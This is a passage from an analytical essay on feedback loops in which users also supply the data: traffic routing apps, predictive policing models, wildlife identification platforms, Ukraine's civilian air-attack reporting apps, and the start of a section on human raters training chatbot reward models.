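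Google can defend the experiment on several grounds. Companies adjust their routing software all the time without asking anyone, and the users here could still pick another route, as Roepel points out. The known losses were tiny, and the gains reached people who do not use Google Maps. The alternative routes used similar roads, which should have kept most of the diverted traffic off residential streets. Ordinary routing also burdens people who have not agreed to it, so the control days were not neutral.

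The strongest objection is to the purpose of the change. Monitor notes that Google normally minimises each user's own travel time, whereas here it tried to lower the average for all vehicles. Drivers may accept that the software changes every week and still assume that it is looking for their own best route. On treatment days, that assumption was sometimes wrong, and drivers had no way to tell, partly because a slightly worse route looks just like an ordinary forecasting error.

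The burden may also have fallen on the same people repeatedly. The altered routing applied to every trip that met a targeted segment and had a good enough alternative. A commuter with such an alternative could have been given the detour on every treatment day, while a neighbour without one got a faster highway for six months. The "under 2 percent of trips" figure does not show how many drivers were in that position. Everyone in the concert crowd eventually came out ahead when its two halves swapped roads, but Google's design did not guarantee a swap.

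Google could have labelled the route "about a minute slower, eases traffic on the highway". Some drivers would have declined, which would have weakened the effect but also shown how many people were willing to help. At the scale of this experiment, it seems likely that enough drivers would have agreed. As the table shows, drivers who agree lose more time as the share diverted rises, and at the system optimum they lose far more than most people would accept voluntarily. The defence that the losses are tiny is convincing when 2 percent of trips are diverted, but not for a permanent system that diverts a third of them.

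### People who never chose the app

Leonia, New Jersey, shows what can happen when traffic is diverted without any coordination. The town lies near the George Washington Bridge into Manhattan, and drivers used its side streets to avoid jams on the approach. In January 2018 the town closed about 60 streets to non-residents at commuting times, but a judge overturned the ban that August. *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018) reported that many cities were banning non-residents from certain streets during commuting hours, while some residents put up fake detour signs or tried to trick the apps.

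According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), the transport researcher Hani Mahmassani warned in 1991 against assuming that better information would automatically improve traffic. Most early studies did find large benefits for informed drivers, as long as there were few of them.

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) suggests what widespread rerouting could do, using a simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area in which every car could change its route in response to traffic. Some 7,000 kilometres of local roads gained traffic in the morning peak, and three quarters of that length got fewer than six extra vehicles. But 440 kilometres of the roads that gained traffic were congested, and on 110 of those kilometres the congestion was new. The harm fell on a small part of the network, mostly in cities such as San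 Francisco, San Jose and Oakland, so an average over all local roads would barely show it.

In London, traffic on motorways and main roads hardly changed between 2009 and 2019, according to City Monitor, but on minor roads it rose from 6.6 to 10.4 billion vehicle miles a year. The timing fits the spread of navigation apps, although deliveries and minicabs multiplied in the same decade. Per mile driven in the UK, a vehicle is also 17 percent more likely to kill or seriously injure a pedestrian on a minor road than on a main road.

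A resident of Bromley in south London told City Monitor that she had stopped cycling on her street around 2013, when traffic "exploded". She suspected that Waze made speeding worse, because cars that speed along an empty street make it look like a faster route and so attract more cars. That is only her guess, but it follows from the way the apps measure travel time. Residents send the apps no signal that would correct this effect.

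The false closure of the A9 in Scotland had a similar effect. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that the diverted traffic prevented people in three Perthshire villages from leaving their homes. The false closure was a fault, whereas the apps in Leonia were working as designed.

Google's experiment avoided this problem mainly by looking for alternative routes on similar types of road. Minimising total travel time would not have avoided it, because an optimum that counts only drivers' time will use a residential street if that saves a thousand drivers a minute each, whatever the people living there think. The main outcomes Arora and Kreidieh report are speed and fuel, which leave out noise and the danger to a child crossing the road. A full system optimum would have to include noise and danger, but phones in moving cars do not measure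 them.

### The French decree

France tried to change drivers' choices by requiring apps to give them more information. Decree 2022-1119 of August 2022 required services such as Google Maps and Waze to state the greenhouse gases and air pollutants that each suggested route would produce, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022). The companies also had to publish their calculation methods. The apps had to offer a motorway option at 20 kilometres an hour below the usual speed, according to Pujol's *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?* (2026).

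The slower option under the decree would take more of a driver's time than Google's experiment did, but the driver would choose it knowingly. Driving 100 kilometres takes about 46 minutes at the French motorway limit of 130 kilometres an hour and about 54 and a half minutes at 110, a difference of more than eight minutes. It is hard to say how many drivers would have chosen to slow down, since a driver in a hurry can ignore an emissions figure as easily as a slower route.

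Drivers would also have learned little about congestion from the required figures, which cover the emissions of the driver's own trip but not the delay and extra fuel use that one more car causes for the cars behind it. In Pigou's example, a driver could read such a figure and still not know that taking the second road adds 0.6 minutes of delay for everyone else on it.

Coyote, a French company that makes driver-assistance devices and apps, challenged the decree. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled it a year after it was issued.

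## Police patrols directed by reports that patrols produce

When a police department uses software to decide where to send its officers, the officers act on the software's advice and supply much of its data, so they are both its users and its sensors. The people they stop, search or protect usually have no say in where the patrols go. Residents of a heavily patrolled district are in a similar position to the residents of Leonia, who had to live with routes that apps gave to other people.

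Each day, place-based crime prediction software uses police reports to rank small areas of a city by the crime it expects there. Patrols go to the top-ranked areas and file more reports. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. Some predictive policing tools score individuals instead of places.

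PredPol, the best-known place-based program, borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. Its predicted crime rate for area r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω at once, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over its whole life, one recorded crime adds θ expected crimes to the forecast.

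Race does not appear in the formula. According to The Markup (2021), the company argued that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. But a crime enters the formula only if somebody has recorded it. A burglary is usually recorded because the victim calls the police, wherever the patrols are, while drug possession is recorded because an officer searched someone. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of incident "reported" and the second "discovered", and the discovered incidents produce the feedback loop.

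### Drug arrests and drug use in Oakland

To find out how far police records can stray from actual crime, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences in Oakland, California, using an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a 2011 national health survey that asks people about drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for each square on a grid of the city.

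Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. They had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The patrols in this first simulation found nothing new, so there was no feedback yet, and the algorithm's forecasts only repeated the pattern in the arrests.

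A second simulation added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and included those extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption, and a realistic figure would depend on the offence. An officer who walks the same block twice as often may well find more drugs, but is unlikely to double the number of recorded car thefts, because owners report those anyway.

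The survey estimates also have weaknesses. They assume that people in Oakland use drugs at similar rates to people of the same age, sex and background nationwide. They also measure drug use rather than all drug crime, and street dealing may be more concentrated than use. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. A more serious limitation, as The Markup points out, is that the study did not examine any predictions that a police department had used. The Markup adds that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. The Oakland study therefore establishes what the algorithm does with drug arrest data, but not how often anyone gives it such data.

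### An urn that cannot learn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem with one officer and two areas. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The proportions of the two colours represent the department's current estimate of where crime happens. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate and treats both areas alike, which is generous to the police.

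Suppose that a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either Northside or Southside, but the urn starts with six balls for Northside and four for Southside. The next recorded crime will be in Northside with a probability of 0.6, giving it 7 of 11 balls, and otherwise Northside will have 6 of 11. Its expected share is then

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. The same holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60 percent forever.

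In any single run, the share drifts for a while and then settles at a value that depends on chance. The final values follow a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each kind. If the urn starts with six and four balls, Southside ends up with more than half the patrols about a quarter of the time, even though it started behind. If it starts with 600 and 400, the final share is rarely more than three percentage points from 60 percent. A long history of uneven patrolling therefore makes the mistake more likely to persist than a short one does.

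Of 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to Northside and find 60 crimes, while 400 go to Southside and find 40. The rate of crimes per patrol is 10 percent in both places, but the model keeps only the count of crimes. Northside has 60 percent of the recorded crime and gets 60 percent of the patrols, so the allocation looks sensible, and nothing in the crime file would alert the department that the rates are equal.

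The urn does worse when the true crime rates differ. Suppose patrols find a crime on 11 percent of visits to Northside and 10 percent of visits to Southside. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so Northside should get 52.4 percent. But at that split, Northside produces 54.8 percent of newly recorded crimes, because it has more patrols and each patrol is more likely to find a crime. Its share of the urn rises, this brings more patrols, and the gap widens again. Ensign and colleagues proved that Northside eventually gets all the patrols, whatever the starting numbers.

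This shift can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, Northside needs roughly 14,000 more recorded crimes to reach even a 60 percent share, which takes about 135,000 patrols at these rates. The shift is much faster when the difference between the areas is larger or the software stops counting old crimes, as PredPol does. In a simulation with Oakland figures, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and used estimated drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day as the true rates. Based on those rates, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share was heading for 100 percent.

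### Discounting what patrols find

Under the proposed correction, the department draws a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and records the crime only if the two colours differ. In the example with equal crime, it would keep 40 percent of the 60 crimes from Northside and 60 percent of the 40 from Southside, or 24 from each. New records then arrive in equal numbers, and the urn moves towards an even split. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

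A department could filter its data in this way without changing the software or even knowing how it works. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

The filter discards good data, and it cannot correct selection distortion in areas that no patrol visits. Officers still have to visit those areas occasionally, just as some drivers have to try unfamiliar roads to give Waze data on them. A police chief can order officers to go, so the methods of persuasion that Kremer and colleagues worked out for drivers are unnecessary, but residents still bear any harm the extra visits cause.

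Calls from residents supply some of the missing information because they come from both areas, wherever the patrol is. The table applies the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived for a mixture of calls and patrol finds. It gives the two equal weight and assumes that residents call in proportion to the true crime rate.

| Crime rate, Northside and Southside | Correct share of patrols for Northside | Long-run share, patrol finds only | Long-run share, calls included |
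|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 50% | 60% on average, from a 60/40 start | 50% |
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 20% and 10% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |

Calls remove most of the error. Some remains whenever the rates differ, because officers still discover incidents only where they patrol, and they patrol the busier area more often. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that calls alone do not eliminate the loop, but an error of about one percentage point in the second row is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one side of town.

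This result depends heavily on the assumption that people in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report a crime. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to report crime depends on how much they trust the police, which varies between communities. If crime is equal but people in Southside call half as often, Northside gets two thirds of the patrols in the long run, and discounting the crimes that patrols find does not remove that bias. A call is a request for an officer as well as evidence of a crime, so a neighbourhood that wants more patrols has a reason to call more often.

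### The field trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence on the other side comes from real patrols. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported trials with the police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the answer, but the randomised design and the published counts let others check their reasoning.

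Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The patrols were meant to reduce burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day was randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. At the average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4 percent on the algorithm's days and 3.5 percent on the analysts' days, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

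The black, Latino and white shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also about the same. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them:

- from 33 to 61 in Foothill
- from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood, after adjusting for the number of days
- from 102 to 208 in Southwest.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had about two to three times as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were lower in Foothill and statistically unchanged in the other two divisions. Dividing by recorded crime is fair if victims reported the crimes, but to the extent that officers discovered them, it would hide some of the effect of extra policing.

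The trial found no evidence that the algorithm added racial bias to arrests, but it could have missed a moderate amount. On the algorithm's days, the boxes produced only about 6 percent of all arrests, so even a large change there would barely show in a whole division's figures. Within the Southwest boxes, arrests of black people rose from 71 to 158 and arrests of white people stayed at six. The black share rose from 70 to 76 percent, but with numbers this small, that could easily be chance. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose choices may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

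The trial is a limited answer to the simulations because it mostly concerns a different kind of system. Its forecasts used property crimes of the kind that victims report, so feedback from crimes that officers find themselves should be weak. The trial also did not track whether the forecasts became more lopsided over time. Comparing days could not have shown this, because a crime recorded on one kind of day stays in the history that both the analysts and the algorithm use. Brantingham and colleagues themselves thought that pessimism "may be warranted" if a department used arrests or crimes that depend on officers' discretion.

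The trial shows that patrols can prevent crime, which the urn leaves out. If a forecast brings officers to a street and burglars stay away, fewer burglaries enter the records and the next forecast falls, so the loop corrects itself much as a traffic forecast does. The loop runs away if patrols add more records by finding crime than they prevent by deterring it. For burglary, patrols probably prevent more records than they add. The opposite is most likely for drug possession, the offence that Lum and Isaac simulated.

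### Who uses it now

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited predicting whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover maps that predict where crime will occur.

Britain is moving towards wider use of predictive policing. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK found that 32 police forces had used geographic crime prediction or related profiling tools, though some may since have dropped them. All the forces in Wales confirmed to Amnesty that they used hotspot mapping, which can be as simple as marking where past crimes cluster. West Midlands Police has had software for predicting knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022, and Amnesty says the software was wrong eight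 times out of ten.

Amnesty also collected figures on stops, which the Los Angeles trial lacked. In the West Midlands in 2024, police stopped and searched 10.3 of every 1,000 black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people. In the London borough of Lambeth, police had begun using a place-based risk model in part of the borough. Between December 2020 and October 2021, 80 percent of stops and searches in Lambeth of people the police recorded as black led to no further action. These figures show heavy and unequal policing in places that use the tools, but without a comparison area or period, they cannot show how much of it the tools caused.

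More recent evidence of use comes from campaigners. In *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, a notice for a meeting in September 2026, Open Rights Group says the Metropolitan Police currently uses "crime-predicting" technologies. The group says the same of Greater Manchester Police and Avon and Somerset Police in its Manchester and Bristol notices. The term may include tools that score people.

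In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban on predictive policing in England and Wales that would have covered predictions based on a person's location, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reported. A House of Lords inquiry had warned in 2022 of a "vicious circle" in which police use historic arrest data to send patrols back to areas they already patrol heavily. But in August 2025 the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a predictive crime map of England and Wales for 2030, with £4 million for prototypes. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the locations of past incidents.

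According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the next phase will develop the map down to street level and run local pilots that aim to cut targeted crime by 30 percent, beginning with knife crime. Knife crime can include carrying a knife, which officers often discover by searching people. If the map counts knives found this way, sending more patrols to a marked street could raise recorded knife crime there even if fewer people are carrying knives.

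## Public reporting apps for wildlife and for air attacks

People post wildlife sightings on iNaturalist, a website and app, for pleasure and often to identify a moth or plant they have seen, whereas police officers file reports because it is their job. By January 2026, more than 4 million accounts had each added at least one observation with a date, a location and a photograph or sound recording (iNaturalist, 2026).

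When a user uploads a photograph to iNaturalist, a computer vision model suggests species it might show. The user picks one or types another name, and other users agree or propose something else. A record can become "research grade", which qualifies it for sharing with scientific databases. According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, the main conditions are that the organism is wild and that more than two thirds of the people who identified it agree on the species. Users can also vote to accept a broader group, such as a genus, if the species can't be identified from the photograph.

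The observer counts as one of the identifiers, so one other person can confirm the record by agreeing. If a third person disagrees, exactly two thirds agree, which is not enough, so the record has to wait for a fourth. Confirmed records then help train the next vision model. The model announced in iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* used data exported in September 2024 and covered 94,758 species and other groups.

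### Two identifiers and one suggestion

Suppose a photograph shows one of two similar moths, and the model and each identifier get 10 percent of such photographs wrong. If two identifiers judge independently, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so 1 in 82 of the records they agree on is wrong.

Now suppose both people see the model's suggestion, and each accepts it unchecked half the time. Each still gets 10 percent of photographs wrong, but their mistakes now tend to fall on the same photographs, so the second person catches fewer of them.

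| How often each person accepts the suggestion unchecked | Photographs on which the two agree | Agreed records that are wrong | Model's score against agreed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82% | 1.2% | 89% |
| Half the time | 86.5% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Always | 100% | 10% | 100% |

As the two rely more on the suggestion, more records reach research grade and more of those are wrong. The model's score also rises, although the model is the same in every row. This problem of recycled labels can also affect iNaturalist's own scoring. Version 2.16 scored 90.7 percent on research-grade records that were not used in its training. According to a description in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, the scoring compares the model's answers to the community's label, "not to any 'expert' standard".

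The more often identifiers follow the suggestions, the more the score is inflated. The online workers whom Schroeder and colleagues recruited readily followed suggestions, but they were tagging conversations and had no special expertise. By contrast, many people who identify beetles on iNaturalist know a lot about them. A proper test would show the same photographs to some identifiers with the suggestion and to others without it.

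A user's account in the forum thread *New Computer Vision Model Released* shows how a model and its users' records can affect each other. The model had not yet learned one species, and nearly all the records of that species were labelled as another. After users corrected the old records, the next model included the missing species, and its first suggestion told the two apart almost every time in a few spot checks. Retraining spread the correction, but only after someone who knew the species had made it. The user also suspected that the records were easy to clean up because the mistakes were predictable.

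### How often confirmed records are right

In January 2024, iNaturalist began testing its records by asking selected users to identify a sample of them again. It treated these validators' answers as correct and checked the existing labels against them. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct* reports the first result. Of the 13 research-grade records that proved wrong, eight showed an organism from a different branch of the tree of life than the label gave, and three had a more precise name than the evidence supported.

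In its second test, iNaturalist (2024) found that 97 percent of research-grade records were correct, compared with 79 percent of those still awaiting identification. Confirmation probably explains only part of that gap, since photographs that are easy to identify also get confirmed sooner. A third test, with 10,000 records and more than 2,750 validators, again found 95 percent accuracy (iNaturalist, 2024), as did a fourth, reported in iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024).

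If the validators shared a misconception with the original identifiers, or relied on the same suggestions, these tests would count the error as correct. An outside check is therefore more useful than a fifth round of the same tests. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* describes a check by 50 experts, who examined plant records from three national parks and found research-grade records to be 97 percent accurate. An older iNaturalist experiment, also described in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, had found accuracy of only about 85 percent, ranging from 91 percent for birds to 65 percent for the worst group.

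Even if the 97 percent figure is correct, it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare species. If 990 photographs show a common moth and 10 show a rare lookalike, labelling them all as the common moth is 99 percent accurate but removes the rare moth from the map. The vision model then has no correctly labelled examples of the rare moth to learn from.

iNaturalist has some protection against this. Its method for combining identifications gives slightly more weight to people who disagree, because, as iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* explains, dissenters often turn out to be right. Observers can also reject the community's verdict on their own records. The site marks identifications that users picked from the model's suggestions, so a researcher could give less weight to two that both came from there. The mark does not catch a person who reads the suggestion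 and then types the same name.

If a county has at least ten other records of a species and users have marked 80 percent of them as planted or captive, the software automatically votes that the next one is not wild. This saves a lot of work with garden roses, but a rose that has escaped into the woods also starts with a "not wild" vote.

### Where birdwatchers go

Even if every label is correct, the map can be wrong because people photograph wildlife where and when it suits them. During Moth Week in July 2026, nearly 50,000 accounts added nearly 350,000 observations, according to iNaturalist (2026). An analyst who didn't account for the event might mistake the increase in reporting for an increase in moths.

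eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs for birdwatchers, has a stronger version of the problem because it tells its users where to go. It maps popular sites and sends alerts about rare birds. Birdwatchers visit those sites and report what they find, which makes the sites look even richer.

Its main remedy is the complete checklist, on which observers list every bird they could identify and state how long they watched and how far they walked. Suppose woodpeckers are equally common in two woods, one of them famous. Birdwatchers submit 100 checklists from the famous wood and 10 from the other, and 30 percent of each set include a woodpecker. The famous wood has ten times as many woodpecker records, but the rate per checklist is the same. Police patrol records usually lack a denominator like the number of checklists, which is why the urn model could not detect that two districts had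 equal crime.

The rate is misleading when the bird attracts the visitors. If an alert brings 50 people to see a single owl, they submit 50 accurate checklists that all include it. Researchers often deal with this by keeping only one checklist per small area and week, but this doesn't provide any data about a wood that nobody visits.

Cornell's companion app Merlin can feed its own species labels back into the records it relies on. It suggests names for birds from a photograph or their song, using eBird records to judge which species are likely at that place and date, and its users can then enter the birds in eBird. eBird asks them to confirm a bird for themselves first, and it automatically flags species and counts that are unusual for the area for a volunteer to review. A reviewer will probably question a false report of an eagle owl, but a false report of a common robin will probably pass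 where robins are expected. The filter is therefore weakest where Merlin's suggestions are most likely to agree with earlier records.

### Civilians as air-raid spotters

Ukraine's military intelligence announced an app in October 2022 that lets civilians report missiles, drones and aircraft to the air defence forces, as Mezha's *ePPO a mobile application for informing about cruise missiles and kamikaze drones* (2022) reported. The volunteer group Technari developed it. Hills can hide low-flying missiles from radar, and sometimes only a person on the ground sees or hears them, according to Ukrinform's *EPPO app helps Ukraine close sky by 80%*.

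A user of the ePPO app first proves their identity through Diia, the state app that holds Ukrainians' digital documents. When they notice a target, they select its type, point the phone towards it and press a red button. According to the deputy defence minister, the report appears on air defence officers' maps within two to seven seconds, software predicts the target's path, and mobile crews try to shoot it down (Perepechko, 2024, *The “ePPO” application helps to close the Ukrainian sky by 80%*).

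At first only the military saw the results. Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* (2023) reported that in August 2023 the app began warning its users too. Technari's founder, Hennadiy Suldin, hoped that people who ignored the general sirens would move away from their windows if they were warned about a target minutes away. ePPO's users now both report targets and receive warnings, so their reports also affect when their neighbours take cover.

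Suldin said that 343,000 people were using the app by then and that the last massive attack had produced 530 alerts. He wanted at least 620, and especially more users in the countryside, because anti-aircraft gunners valued one signal from a village as much as ten from a city. When ten people on one city street report the same drone, the later reports add little to the first. A village where nobody has the app looks the same on the map as a village with nothing overhead. Wildlife apps have the same selection distortion, but its consequences are much graver here.

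Officials and the developers say the ePPO app has helped air defence considerably. Andreikovets, in *The developer of the “ePPO” informed about the first missile shot down*, reports Suldin's account of a Kalibr cruise missile that a crew shot down over southern Ukraine on 22 October 2022, after radar had missed it and several civilians had reported it. That account is plausible and specific, unlike a deputy minister's claim in late 2024 that users help to "close" the sky "by 80%", which the deputy minister did not define. Perepechko's figures for October 2024 show that Ukraine shot down 1,185 of 2,023 attack drones, or 59 percent, and lost track of another 738. These figures don't explain the 80 percent or show how many drones the crews would have missed without the app, which by then had 600,000 downloads and 200,000 active users.

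### Reports about enemy troops

The eVorog ("e-Enemy") chatbot collects slower-moving information. Ukraine's digital ministry created it after the invasion began so that civilians could report the positions of Russian soldiers and equipment, mostly from occupied or front-line regions. In the Censor.NET article *eVorog bot has already been used by 628 thousand Ukrainians*, digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a user in the Zaporizhzhia region sent the location of a Russian electronic warfare device the ministry had asked about, and that the army destroyed it the next day.

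In March 2025 Fedorov said the bot had received more than 660,000 reports in three years, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot* (2025). That averages about 4,200 a week, but he said only hundreds a week were then arriving. Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* later gave 674,000 as the number of civilians who had used the bot. The number of users cannot equal the number of reports, since one user alone had sent 347. Neither total measures how many reports were accurate or useful.

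### What an identity check can filter out

Russia has an obvious reason to send Ukraine false reports, whereas few people gain anything from misidentifying wildlife. Fedorov said that logging in through Diia guarantees that reports come from "actual Ukrainians" rather than Russians spreading hoaxes. Suldin made a similar argument for ePPO in Media Center Ukraine's *ePPO app has been in operation for a year* (2023).

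The login makes it hard for one attacker to pose as a thousand witnesses, a common attack on navigation apps, and lets the operators block anyone who keeps sending nonsense. But it verifies only the sender's identity, so a report can still be wrong. A verified user can mistake a motorcycle for a drone, and a Russian soldier who takes a verified user's phone in an occupied town can use it to write to eVorog. Russia can also deceive the observers themselves. Perepechko describes Russia's heavy use of decoy drones to overwhelm air defences, and an honest user who hears a decoy will report it.

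The military can now compare civilian reports with other sources. Janes describes a network of thousands of cheap acoustic sensors, developed by the Ukrainian organisation Skyfortress, that sends its data to the national air defence network, Virazh. Microphones can miss things or break, but they don't carry the risk that someone will be persuaded to send a false report.

Public warnings also need protection, because an attacker can read them. In October 2026 Ukraine's prime minister announced that the official Air Alert app would show the movement of drones and missiles but not their exact positions, according to Радіо Свобода's *Корецький*. The military sends verified threat data to the app's operators, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Чи вплинув злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога" на роботу військових* (2026). On 1 November hackers broke into an operator's workstation and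 sent users false warnings of chemical danger and street fighting in Kyiv. They did not need to submit a false report because they could issue warnings directly.

24 Канал's *Відновлено роботу застосунку "Повітряна тривога"* (2026) reports that when the target map returned, users had to log in through Diia to see it, which was meant to make it harder for Russia to follow its drones' routes on the map. Sirens and shelter maps stayed open to everyone. Russia also recruits civilian observers. УНН's *Ворог розширює мережу Telegram-ботів для збору інформації про наслідки ударів по Україні* (2026) reports a Ukrainian government warning about Telegram bots that pay for photographs of strike damage. Sending these photographs to the bots is a crime in Ukraine.

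### Whether a report makes a civilian a target

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a joint operation that does. And its purpose must be to support one side against the other. The guidance counts passing on targeting information for a specific attack as direct participation.

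The Zaporizhzhia report fits this description closely. An ePPO report may fit too, since a gun crew uses it within seconds to destroy a Russian weapon. If so, Russian forces could lawfully attack someone who is sending a report. Russia could also put that person on trial, because civilians lack the immunity that protects captured soldiers from prosecution for fighting. Other civilians may also be at risk, because soldiers who know that any phone could be used to direct fire may start to treat everyone holding one as a threat. Under the same treaty, governments must protect their civilians from the dangers of military operations, and a state app that invites civilians to take part in those operations is in tension with that duty.

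One reply is that much of what people send to eVorog is probably general information about troop movements, which analysts combine with other intelligence before anyone plans an attack, so its link to any particular harm is indirect. A better reply for ePPO is that the guidance excludes the defence of oneself or others against unlawful violence. A person who reports a drone heading for a block of flats is defending others in this way. But the person usually cannot tell whether the drone is heading for flats or for an airbase, which would be a lawful target.

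On the Red Cross reading of "for such time", protection returns once the act is over, and pressing a button takes seconds. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war rejects that reading for people who take part repeatedly, so on its view the user with 347 reports would be in a much weaker position than somebody who reported one missile. In either case, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and seeing somebody hold a phone is not enough to remove that doubt.

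For ePPO users far from the front, the legal risk seems real but small in practice, because Russian forces have almost no way to find out who sent a report. The danger is much greater for eVorog users under occupation, where soldiers can search phones. Fedorov told users to report only when it was safe and then to delete the pictures, the chat and the messenger's cache. Ukraine could reduce the legal problem for ePPO by using civilian reports only to warn other civilians, since a warning to take cover is not part of an attack. But the reports would then no longer help Ukraine shoot down missiles.

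### How long a report can wait

iNaturalist gave its first validators two weeks to answer, and a user can still correct a photograph of a beetle ten years after somebody posted it. A delay costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to ask for another opinion whenever there is doubt. An attack drone at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in a minute, and a cruise missile at 900 covers 15. Even the two to seven seconds that ePPO needs to show a report are enough for the missile to fly between 0.5 and 1.75 kilometres.

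Suppose that ignoring a real drone does 20 times as much harm as sending a crew out for nothing. Crews should then respond to any report with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being real, or about 5 percent. A biologist would not accept a species record on those odds. If an enemy adds ten false reports to every real one, the chance falls to 1 in 11, and crews should still respond to every report as long as there are enough of them. But they will soon run out, so a flood of false reports is much more dangerous than a single one, and ePPO has to check its users before they report anything.

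The other checks have to come afterwards, when officers can compare the night's reports with radar tracks and wreckage, and block users who were repeatedly wrong. A lack of reports is harder to check. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Is a Russian drone near you right now?* that some drones never appear on one of the public tracking maps, whose makers warn that an empty screen does not prove that the sky is safe.

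## Raters whose judgments train chatbots

A company that asks people which of two chatbot answers is better often has no independent evidence to check their judgments against. It uses the ratings as its measure of quality, so a chatbot trained on them can learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment.

A rater may be a paid worker who has no use for the answer, a volunteer, or an ordinary user. Only raters who go on to use the chatbot are both served by it and a source of its training data, but any rater can distort what it learns.

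### From comparisons to behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers compared different models' answers to prompts that people had typed into earlier versions of the model.

People can't judge every answer that a chatbot writes during training, so developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score u, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

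P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

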